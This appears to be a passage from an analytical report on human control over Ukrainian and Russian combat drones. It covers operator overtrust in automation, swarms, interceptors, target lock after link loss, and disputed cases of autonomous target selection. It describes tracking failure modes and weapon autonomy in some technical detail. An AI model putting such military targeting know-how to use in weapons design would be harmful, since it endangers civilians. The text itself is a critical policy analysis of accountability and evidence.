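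Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. Some participants may have trusted their first answer rather than distrusted the software, but the experiment could not separate the two. Either reason would have the same effect on an attack if the operator ignored a program that correctly labelled a vehicle an ambulance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

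The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the study can't prove this because the cadets were volunteers and took part in 2025, three years after the public sample. They also had no experience operating drones under fire.

People followed bad advice far more often in another experiment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants tried to recall the symbol, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

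In the first study, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for initial answers overall. In the second, with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3% of such answers even though the robot had told them it could be wrong, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Holbrook and colleagues used ordinary volunteers and did not try to imitate military procedure, so their percentages don't predict how drone crews would behave. The cadets in the West Point study could compare the aircraft with a guide, but the volunteers in the missile experiment had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. They could take as long as they liked to decide, but they couldn't see the symbol again. An FPV pilot who sees a few grey pixels under the label "tank" also has little to check the label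 against, and may well accept it.

Having to check many suggestions makes the problem worse. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, reports that the country's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve these findings without really reviewing them. A single analyst could hardly review them properly at that rate, but ten on duty at all times would have more than 8 minutes for each. Judging whether review is adequate therefore requires knowing the number of reviewers as well as the number of targets.

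The article adds that this kind of rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of that account. They consider it "likely incorrect" that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets suggested by the Lavender system, as early reports claimed, and attribute the results to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving each operator more time would not have solved the problem, because the standard was set at the wrong level.

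*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that passive monitoring is not enough once a system acts under supervision, and calls for fixed points at which a person must review what the system is doing. The Cipher Brief suggests limiting the number of urgent alerts each person receives and treating approval rates close to 100% as a warning sign. A high rate could also mean that the software is usually right. An army could test this by adding known false targets to the list that operators review and counting how many they reject.

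### Swarms

In a swarm, many drones coordinate their movements, and a person directs the group. *GURU* (2026) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots in its OFFSET programme. Another DARPA programme, CODE, let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite positioning.

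At that scale, nobody can look at each aircraft in turn, because spending just 5 seconds on each of 250 robots would take almost 21 minutes. *GURU* therefore has the person set goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft manage their own movement and coordination. This may work well for flight, because software can react much faster than a person to prevent collisions.

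Authorisation is harder to share out. If the operator has to approve each target, decisions queue up again. If the operator instead uses one command to approve attacks on every armoured vehicle in a valley, they are approving a category of target and an area, and may never see most of the vehicles. The term "human authorisation" can describe both arrangements.

Swarms also tire their operators. In the *From One to Many* (2024) experiment, people who directed a larger group of active robots showed signs of higher mental load and emotional arousal. A display can reduce the load by summarising what the swarm detects, but the summary leaves things out. If it shows one symbol for twelve vehicles, for example, the operator can't see that one of them is a school bus. Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, that software has already filtered,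 combined and ranked the information on the operator's screen.

Some researchers think control of individual machines is the wrong standard. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the person in charge of many robots to an officer who tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. Armies have long worked this way, but the method relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and can see when following it would defeat that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several of the principles behind the method only in some contexts. A sergeant told to stop all vehicles on a road would probably let an ambulance with wounded children through, but a swarm would do so only if its designers had foreseen the case and its cameras could recognise it.

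### Interceptor drones

The case for automatic attack is strongest in defence against other drones. Russia's older long-range drones fly at about 150 to 180 km/h and its new jet-powered ones at more than 300 to 400 km/h, according to Centrum.cz's *Raketa za 30 milionů je minulost. Ukrajina posílá proti Shahedům stíhací drony*. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as 6 seconds. The extra speed alone would still leave about 20 to 35 seconds, so the 6-second figure probably applies when the crew also notices the drone late, for example because the jet-powered drones fly much higher.

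Ukraine increasingly uses small, fast interceptor drones to chase and destroy attacking drones. The time their pilots have to act depends on the direction of approach. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h towards a drone flying at 180 km/h, and the pilot can recognise the drone at 500 metres. The pilot then has less than 4 seconds before impact if the two meet head-on, and 15 seconds if the interceptor approaches from behind.

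Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June 2026 that a new system had automated 95% of an interception and passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. By his account, the operator still selects the target and orders the strike, and the interceptor then flies to the target, recognises it and locks on by itself. The Cipher Brief describes a more autonomous Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, which does not need human approval for each attack.

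The article argues that automatic fire under human supervision can save civilians in a mass attack. Suppose 60 drones approach a city within ten minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each interception. One operator can approve 30, and the other 30 may hit the city and kill people. Two operators could in theory handle all 60, but if the drones arrived within two minutes, the city would need ten operators and a way to stop them from choosing the same targets.

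The argument depends on the interceptors hitting the right targets. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* points out that there is no public independent technical evaluation of the system Fedorov announced, and that airliners, friendly drones and decoys may share the same airspace. Horowitz and Kahn cite two earlier accidents with automatic air defences, in 2003, in which failures in the tracking and identification software of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The operators' organisation routinely used the automatic settings.

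Supervisors also need enough time to intervene. A person who takes more than a second to react can't veto a shot fired within a fraction of a second. The supervisor then controls the system mainly by deciding where and when it may fire, what speeds and heights count as hostile, and when to switch it off. But an interceptor drone may fly for several minutes before it reaches its target. If its link holds, a supervisor could let it launch automatically and still call it back on learning that the target is a friendly aircraft. The need for speed is therefore a better reason for automatic launch than for removing the abort command.

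The case for automatic defence does not extend easily to attacks on ground targets. Defenders can close the airspace over a city to civil flights, so a fast object heading for a power station is very likely to be a weapon with nobody on board. But roads near the front may still carry ambulances and families. Defenders also can't postpone the decision, because the incoming drone will explode if they do nothing, whereas a pilot who has too little time to check a truck can usually turn away.

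## Automatic guidance to a target the operator has chosen

With target lock, the pilot chooses the target and software steers the last part of the flight. If the link then fails, the attack still goes ahead. The pilot therefore has to finish judging the target before the lock, often from farther away than when steering by hand until impact.

### From mark to impact

The pilot flies to the target area by hand and searches the live video. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which the pilot finds a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard computer takes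 control. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the aircraft, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

The pilot can keep watching for as long as the video lasts. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can also adjust the drone's course slightly during the dive, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour. Bondar reports that Ukrainian practice lets operators override automatic functions, but she mentions only these small corrections for VGI-9, so it is unclear whether its pilot can call off the attack. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying towards whatever it is tracking.

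The pilot chooses what to attack and when, based on what the screen shows at the moment of the lock. While the link works, the pilot gives up little control by handing over the steering, and may have more attention free to watch the surroundings. The pilot loses much more control if the link fails, because they can no longer abort the attack, and they do not choose when that happens.

### TFL-1 and the last 500 metres

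The Fourth Law's TFL-1 is a small camera and computer that manufacturers build into FPV drones. The company says the module flies the drone for the last 500 metres, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. Reporters watched a test in a field outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The company chose the place, the car and the pilot, so the test is weak evidence of how often the system works in combat.

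The distance from which an operator can designate a target is growing. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported in July that a newer drone with the company's software allows this from up to 1,000 metres away, including for a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. It said a human still finds the target and commits the drone to the strike.

At 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), a drone reaches a stationary target 500 metres away in 18 seconds and one 1,000 metres away in 36 seconds. A target that is moving away can take much longer to reach. Suppose a drone at this speed locks onto a truck 500 metres ahead that is driving away at 80 km/h. The drone gains only 20 km/h on the truck, so it needs 90 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck has driven 2 km. In that time the truck could go from an empty road into a village, and if the link had failed early in the chase, nobody could stop the attack.

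Locking on earlier, from farther away, also means working with a poorer image of the target. With the small thermal camera described earlier, an observer has only an even chance of noticing a vehicle at all from 1,000 metres. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that FPV cameras cannot recognise targets at 500 metres. This is consistent with The Fourth Law's claim, because software can follow a patch of pixels without identifying the object. A drone can therefore lock onto something that neither the pilot nor the computer has recognised, unless a better camera or another drone watching the target allows the pilot to recognise it first.

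### Reported strikes after a lost link

The best-known case is a Ukrainian strike in November 2025 on "what appeared to be a Russian tank", described in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). The pilot, call sign Mex, told Reuters that his brigade could not have hit the target, 20 km away, without the guidance. Pavlov and Hunder explain that drones of this type can continue after losing contact, but do not say that this one did. The weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe later wrote that the link had failed, that a human had selected the target, and that the drone guided itself through the final phase. She gives no source for the lost link, so this detail is less certain than the strike itself.

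*Ukranian Drones*, a reposted New York Times report, describes a better-documented attack on a warehouse in Borysivka that Russian soldiers were using. The drone was a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot flipped a switch to release it from his control. It lost its signal on the way down but continued and exploded against an outside wall, while a second drone filmed the result. Earlier drones under human control had missed the building. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

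The warehouse was an easier case for human control than a vehicle because it could not move. But people could still enter or leave after the signal failed, and the software was tracking only the building.

### How often guided and hand-flown drones hit

Several sources estimate how often hand-flown drones succeed. RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimates in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, draws on statistics he kept during six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. Bondar's estimate comes from front-line operators. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats a figure that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in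 2024.

The figures for guided drones mostly come from people who make or use them. Bondar's interviewees worked for military organisations and companies. A DroneXL (2026) article takes its figure for the Bumblebee from a sales pamphlet obtained by a New York Times reporter. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, describes one unit's trial of TFL-1. An estimate for the Hornet, another Ukrainian drone, instead comes from a Russian Telegram channel cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

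| Source | Steering at the end | Success rate | Who counted, and how many flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI | By hand, mostly | 20–40% reach the target | Researchers' estimate |
| Jajcay | By hand | 43% of sorties | One team over six months; no total given |
| CSIS | By hand | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | Operators, in interviews; no count |
| GZERO Media | By hand | 30–50% | Unnamed official; no count |
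| CSIS | Software | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees; no count |
| DroneXL | Software (Bumblebee) | over 70% | Seller's pamphlet; no count tied to the rate |
| RBC-Ukraine | Software (TFL-1) | 10 out of 10 | One unit's first launches |
| Modern Ghana | Software, in part (Hornet) | above 80% | Russian Telegram channel; no count |

Jajcay is the most explicit about what he counted, and his team's success rate could be anywhere from 20 to 53% depending on the definition. His 43% includes only sorties in which the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. Adding the roughly 10% in which the drone hit but the warhead failed would raise the rate to about 53%. Counting missions that his team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming would instead lower it from 43% to between 20 and 30%.

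CSIS's figures for guided drones use a looser standard. Interviewees expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", meaning the drone probably hits the tank but not necessarily a weak spot. It's also unclear whether they counted every launch or only drones that got close enough to lock. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 30 before their pilots find a target, and hits with 53 of the other 70. It could report a hit rate of 53% if it counts every launch, or 76% if it counts only the 70 drones whose pilots found a target.

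Bondar concludes that guidance raises a strike's chance of success three to four times, from 10 to 20% without it. The guided rate is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate she gives for skilled pilots. She also reports that one or two guided drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine, but this follows from the same hit rates and isn't separate evidence for them.

The Fourth Law claims two to five times as many successful missions. Defence Matters reports a claim of two to four times and notes that nobody has published independent test data. A fivefold gain is possible only if fewer than one in five hand-flown drones succeed. Ten hits in ten launches is a good result, but the sample is small. A system with a true hit rate of 74% would hit every target in about one of every 20 sets of ten launches. Newspapers are also less likely to report on a unit whose first ten launches went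 badly.

Jajcay's records allow a rough estimate of how much guidance could add. Enemy jamming caused 31% of his team's sorties to fail, friendly jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. If software had guided all of these drones to their targets and their warheads had worked, the success rate would have risen from 43% to about 80%. But target lock cannot help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. If half of these losses came that early, the rate would have been about 62%. The software might also correct some of the pilots' steering errors, but it couldn't prevent warhead failures.

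The Institute for the Study of War's sources suggest that early losses are common. The head of one Ukrainian drone maker said in 2024 that Russian forces placed their jammers along the front line rather than near the target, which made it hard to keep the link after launch. Another called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said that quadcopters with machine vision struggle to get within range of a target. Trench Art argues that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, as it spread to FPV drones in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. If so, his figures no longer describe Ukrainian drones, though they still describe what happens without guidance.

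Guidance very probably raises the hit rate, since it deals directly with one of the main causes of failure, but the size of the gain is much less certain. A unit could measure it by randomly choosing which drones fly with guidance switched on, over the same few weeks and against the same kinds of target, and counting every launch. If the true hit rates were 43% without guidance and 75% with it, about 35 flights of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

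Apart from Jajcay's count, which requires correct identification, these figures don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target. Under the others, hitting a farmer's pickup truck that the pilot mistook for a military one could count as a success.

### How a lock goes wrong

The lock can shift from the marked object to something next to it. Video from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One common cause of such errors is that the software has to keep updating its stored image of the target, which looks bigger and different as the drone approaches. If a little of the background gets into the stored image with each update, the software may end up following the background.

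A longer lock gives the software more time to make a tracking error. At 25 frames per second, it has to find the object again about 450 times in 18 seconds. If it succeeds in 99.9% of frames and each frame is independent, it has a 64% chance of completing the approach without an error. Over 36 seconds, the chance falls to 41%. Real software can recover from a bad frame, and errors tend to cluster, so these figures only illustrate why a lock from twice as far away needs much more reliable tracking.

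The software can also lose a target that disappears from view and then lock onto the wrong one. Suppose a pilot marks an army truck, which drives behind a barn just as the link fails. A grain truck of about the same size comes out the other side, and the software matches it to the marked truck and steers the aircraft into it. A human might have noticed that the grain truck was a different colour or came out too soon, but a thermal camera doesn't show paint colour and the pilot is no longer receiving video.

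In the third kind of failure, the software works correctly. For example, a drone may be following the right truck when its link to the pilot fails 300 metres from the target, and a civilian car then drives up. The drone needs another 11 seconds to arrive, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres. Vehicles within that distance could reach the truck first, and the pilot may not have been able to see most of them when locking on.

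A designer could program the drone to break off its attack when a person appears near the target. But with the small thermal camera in the earlier example, a person becomes recognisable only at about 55 metres, when the drone is two seconds from impact and almost too close to turn away. To turn away in time, the software would have to react to much vaguer shapes, and it would then abandon many attacks because of a bush or a dog.

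### The same object or the same kind of object

Software that follows a marked truck and software that searches for trucks can use the same camera, the same computer and much of the same code. They differ in what they do after losing track of the marked truck. If the drone breaks off, or dives at the place where it last saw the truck, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it searches for that particular truck, it is still trying to carry out that choice, although it may hit the wrong truck. If it accepts any truck it finds, it is selecting its target autonomously, even if a human flew the first 19 km of a 20 km flight.

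Descriptions of real systems often leave unclear whether the operator or the software chooses the target. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system has a memory trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. He said that if he sets a point while still 2 or 3 km from a car, the system will adjust to the car. This does what the pilot intended if there is only one car on the road, but if there are two, the software may decide which one to hit, and the pilot may not have seen both from that distance.

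An expert quoted by UNN goes further, describing a drone that the operator guides to the target's area and that then searches for the target and identifies it independently if contact is lost. The article also uses the term "automatic target reacquisition", which could mean finding the marked vehicle again or finding another that looks like it. A buyer or regulator can check which the drone does by marking one of two similar vehicles, driving it out of sight, cutting the link and watching how the drone responds.

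### The comparison with homing missiles

For decades, armies have used weapons that finish an attack on their own. A pilot firing the American Maverick missile, which entered service in the 1970s, locks its camera onto a target and launches it, and the missile then steers itself. The Javelin anti-tank missile works in much the same way with a thermal image. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that the makers of TFL-1 use the missile industry's term "fire-and-forget". US policy treats such weapons as semi-autonomous if the operator has chosen the target.

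On this view, target lock adds little new, and civilians may be better off with it. Jajcay writes that without it, pilots who are losing the signal near the ground climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum will carry it there. A drone with up to 1.5 kg of explosive may then hit the house next door. Guidance also helps where delay makes accurate steering impossible. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds on some FPV links, during which a truck at 80 km/h moves 44 to 67 metres.

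While its link works, a guided drone can give its operator more control than these missiles do. A Javelin gunner cannot call the missile back after firing, but an FPV pilot who sees a child beside the target may be able to stop the attack if the system has an abort command and there is still time.

The comparison with the Javelin is weaker once the drone's link fails. A missile that averages 200 metres per second covers 2 km in 10 seconds, while a drone that locks on from 1,000 metres takes 36 seconds to reach its target, so the situation around the target has much longer to change. The Javelin gunner also chooses the target through a good sight on the ground and can usually wait before firing. An FPV pilot may have to choose quickly to lock on before jamming starts, using a moving aircraft with a low battery and analogue video, whose poor resolution Bondar mentions.

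Drones with automatic guidance are cheap enough to buy in very large numbers, and The Cipher Brief points out that such numbers change what any person can realistically perceive and authorise in time. A Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $450, while a Javelin missile costs well over $100,000, the price of more than 200 such drones. Target lock was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. McAuliffe wrote in 2026 that reports still suggested the share was small, but that reliable numbers were unavailable.

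Automatic guidance also lets more people fly these aircraft. According to Bondar, soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, compared with about five weeks for the basic FPV course that Jajcay describes. Shorter training makes sense for steering, which the software now does, but it does not teach a new pilot to tell an army truck from a civilian one on a bad screen. An army could use some of the time it saves on flying lessons to teach this.

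Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, raises a broader objection in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, calling the human in the loop an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. This applies less to a pilot who finds a target unaided and then switches on the lock, because the software has not suggested a target. It applies more to a pilot using the Bumblebee, which, according to its pamphlet, highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot spots them, so that marking a highlighted shape means approving the software's suggestion.

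Better guidance also makes a pilot's mistakes deadlier. If pilots mark 100 civilian vehicles by mistake, they hit 15 at a hit rate of 15% and 75 at a hit rate of 75%. Some pilots steering by hand would also notice the mistake in the last second or two, when the picture is sharpest, and turn away. If the link fails before then, a hand-flown drone usually falls to the ground, while a guided one hits the vehicle its pilot marked.

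## Aircraft that select their own targets

In autonomous target selection, people decide beforehand what kind of object the aircraft may attack and where it may search, and the aircraft attacks an object that fits. Unlike with target lock, a pilot does not need to mark a particular object. The people who launched the aircraft may never learn which object it hit.

### Harpy and the radar signal

Armies have had aircraft that select their own targets for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a loitering munition, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect radars to operate. It circles there until its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in its memory, then dives at the source. The researchers Bode and Watts wrote on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog in 2023 that the Harpy is a widely accepted example of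 an autonomous weapon because it can attack based on sensor data without human intervention.

The crew still keeps some control, because radar signals are distinctive. Each type of radar transmits at characteristic frequencies and in a characteristic pulse pattern, and trucks, houses and people transmit nothing similar. A specialist can read the list of stored signals and see what the weapon will ignore. Planners can also look up which airports, weather stations and ships use radar in the search area, and choose another area if there are too many.

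Suppose the area holds two enemy radars and one airport radar, and the software has a 1% chance of mistaking the airport's signal for an enemy's. If the munition is equally likely to come across any of the three first, it has over a 99% chance of attacking an enemy radar. Now suppose a drone with a camera searches for trucks in an area with five army trucks and 15 civilian ones. If it attacks the first truck it finds, it has a 25% chance of attacking an army truck, even though the software correctly identifies every truck as a truck.

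A matching signal doesn't show what surrounds the radar, so the Harpy will dive on an air-defence unit even if it is parked beside a block of flats. The crew's control depends on what they knew about the area when they launched the munition, and that control weakens the longer it circles.

### Selecting by camera image

A camera lets software find objects that transmit nothing, so designers can target almost anything with a recognisable shape. However, the target signature is much broader, and the recognition errors described earlier also apply. The signature is also harder to inspect, because nobody can read a neural network's representation of a truck the way a specialist reads a list of frequencies. Users therefore have to test the network to learn what it will attack.

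According to CSIS, the range of recognition software on Ukrainian drones has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in the best conditions. The small thermal camera in the earlier examples could barely detect a vehicle at 1 km, so these figures must involve better cameras or a looser definition of recognition. The software also needs a constant supply of new images as the enemy changes its camouflage, and after an update a commander may no longer know what a drone will attack.

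The search area matters as much as the category. Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions and found that 14 could target people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The models designed to attack people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. A circle with a radius of 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 km covers about 7,900. A commander cannot know who is on every road in an area of that size for six hours.

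Most manufacturers say an operator watches through a two-way link and authorises each attack, and Bode and Watts concluded in 2023 that armies did not appear to be using these munitions as autonomous weapons. They worried more about functions that designers had built in but users had left switched off. Wahid Nawabi, head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". An army under pressure could start using such a function without buying a new aircraft, and outsiders might not notice.

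### What would prove that the software chose

A claim of autonomy can mean that an aircraft is able to select targets, that its users switched this function on, that it selected a target on a particular flight, or that someone was killed as a result. Reports often treat evidence for one of these as proof of all four. The table lists the kinds of evidence in the cases below.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
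|---|---|---|
| No antenna in the wreckage | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Fixed coordinates, or control through a fibre-optic cable |
| No radio signals during the flight | The drone was sending no video by radio | The same, or a radio that only receives |
| A camera and a powerful computer | The drone could analyse images on board | Navigation by terrain, or target lock |
| Object categories in the code | The software could recognise those objects | Software that highlights objects for a pilot, or a function left off on that flight |
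| A log of what the software detected and how it steered | What it selected on that flight | An incomplete or altered log |
| A statement by a maker or official | What the speaker says happened | Sales, politics or an honest mistake |

Several weak signs can add up to a strong case. If a drone has no antenna, no cable and a list of object categories, software most likely picked the target, though people may still have picked the place. A flight log would be the most direct evidence, but none of the published accounts of the cases below includes one.

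### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it against militias a year earlier. The Panel classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. According to Bode and Watts, the report appeared to say that the drone had attacked without human supervision or intervention.

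The Panel's wording describes how people had set up the weapon but does not establish that a particular Kargu-2 picked out and killed a person. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, nobody has confirmed any deaths from autonomous use of the drone in Libya.

STM replied that the operator fully performs the drone's missions, under what it called the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Before the UN report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and image processing with deep learning. Neither statement settles what happened in Libya, because STM had reason to emphasize autonomy when selling the drone and human control after the UN's accusation.

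Wreckage alone also could not show whether the crew or the drone selected the target, because a drone with two modes leaves the same motors and camera whichever mode its crew used. People certainly chose to send the weapon against those militias, but it remains unknown whether they also chose the specific vehicle or person it targeted.

### The Russian V2U

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a recovered V2U, a Russian loitering munition, in June 2025 and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots and image recognition. Russia had used the V2U in combat since February of that year. The agency believes the computer allows the V2U to fly and select targets by itself, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI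 Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone also navigates by matching terrain.

Analysts differ on what the V2U's computer does. McAuliffe calls the V2U fully autonomous and says that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. An analyst quoted by United24 Media wrote that the computer module is for terminal targeting and works like a self-guiding warhead. That could mean the software only steers the drone into a target a person has already chosen.

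The missing communications hardware counts against this weaker reading, at least for the later versions. Without a link, nobody can mark a vehicle during the flight. Someone could still load coordinates or a picture of a particular building before launch, but the software would have to select any moving target. Earlier versions are harder to judge because the parts the agency listed include a wireless adapter, which could have carried signals in flight or only loaded data on the ground.

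The V2U's computer is weak evidence that the drone selects its own targets. Ukrainian investigators have found the same module in four families of Russian weapons, including an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile, and it can be used for navigation in any of them. People chose at least the V2U's route and the kinds of object its software would recognise. No account shows that the software chose the object hit in a particular strike, so the claim of autonomous selection is based on what the drone was built to do.

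### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. He said a military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to him, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them.

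AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes one man as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drones had no link to an operator, so nobody could monitor what they detected or call them back. People had chosen the area, the time and the number of drones, and had accepted in advance whatever targets the software would recognise there.

If the account is true, this is the clearest known case of software selecting people to attack. McAuliffe doubts that the software selected the targets, because reports describe the drones as pre-programmed. But a drone programmed with a route and a search area can still select its own target, as the Harpy does. Her objection would hold only if someone had also given the drones fixed coordinates to hit.

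The evidence for the attack itself is thin, and there is no recording of it. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and they found a couple of dead soldiers and one truck, according to Glavcom and InternetUA, which relays an article in *Ars Technica*. Shells, mines or other piloted drones could have caused these losses. Footage of the same ground just before the test would help to rule them out, but nobody has published any.

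Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. He did not name the unit, and the defence ministry did not answer the magazine's questions, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV. The date is also unclear. Inshe TV and Glavcom say the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack.

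He sells drones, and he said that the authorities were discussing looser limits on autonomy with defence companies, so a success story could help his business. But Glavcom reports that the ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and a company has little to gain from inventing a test that might embarrass its government. He also said that Ukraine had never used the technology on a larger scale.

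His description of the results does sound like advertising. He said the drones kill "everything", but ten of them accounted for at most about three reported targets. In an estimate given earlier, another Aero Center executive said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets. Even if the attack took place, nobody outside the unit knows how many drones crashed, missed or found nothing.

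Other outlets repeated the claim with more certainty. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) opens by saying that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the deaths, then adds "if true" two paragraphs later. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the test the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. These accounts all trace back to one interview. Gerald Mako is more careful in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), where he writes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since it officially denies fielding such weapons.

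Mako also points out that drones without a link may leave no video or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. The missing records also make it easy to falsely claim a successful attack.

### Ukrainian statements about Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a system in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets. The targets were fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. McAuliffe adds that the drone had no communication with a pilot and that Ukraine was not yet mass-producing it. As of late August, no deaths from these strikes were publicly known.

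The former minister is a better source than a manufacturer because he ran the ministry responsible and his statement is somewhat at odds with Ukraine's official position. But he had promoted autonomous drones for years, and the accounts of his interview mention no wreckage, video or data that others could check.

They also leave unclear how much of the choice a person made. A fuel depot does not move, so someone may have picked a particular depot from satellite pictures and left only the choice of storage tank to the software. Military equipment may move between planning and attack, so the software probably had more to decide there. The phrase "selects its own targets" could describe both cases.

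Tom's Hardware mentions the 2024 quadcopter attack in the same sentence as Fedorov's statement about Crimea. It is unclear whether Fedorov confirmed the attack or the article was repeating Kokhanovskyy's claim, so the sentence is weak evidence for that claim.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Investigators have published far more about a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a group of about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

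The *New York Times* investigation, published on 24 August, drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why these sources believe no pilot was involved. The drones carried cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group transmitted radio signals. The data was not encrypted, so experts could view the stored pictures of the terrain and read code that showed what kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

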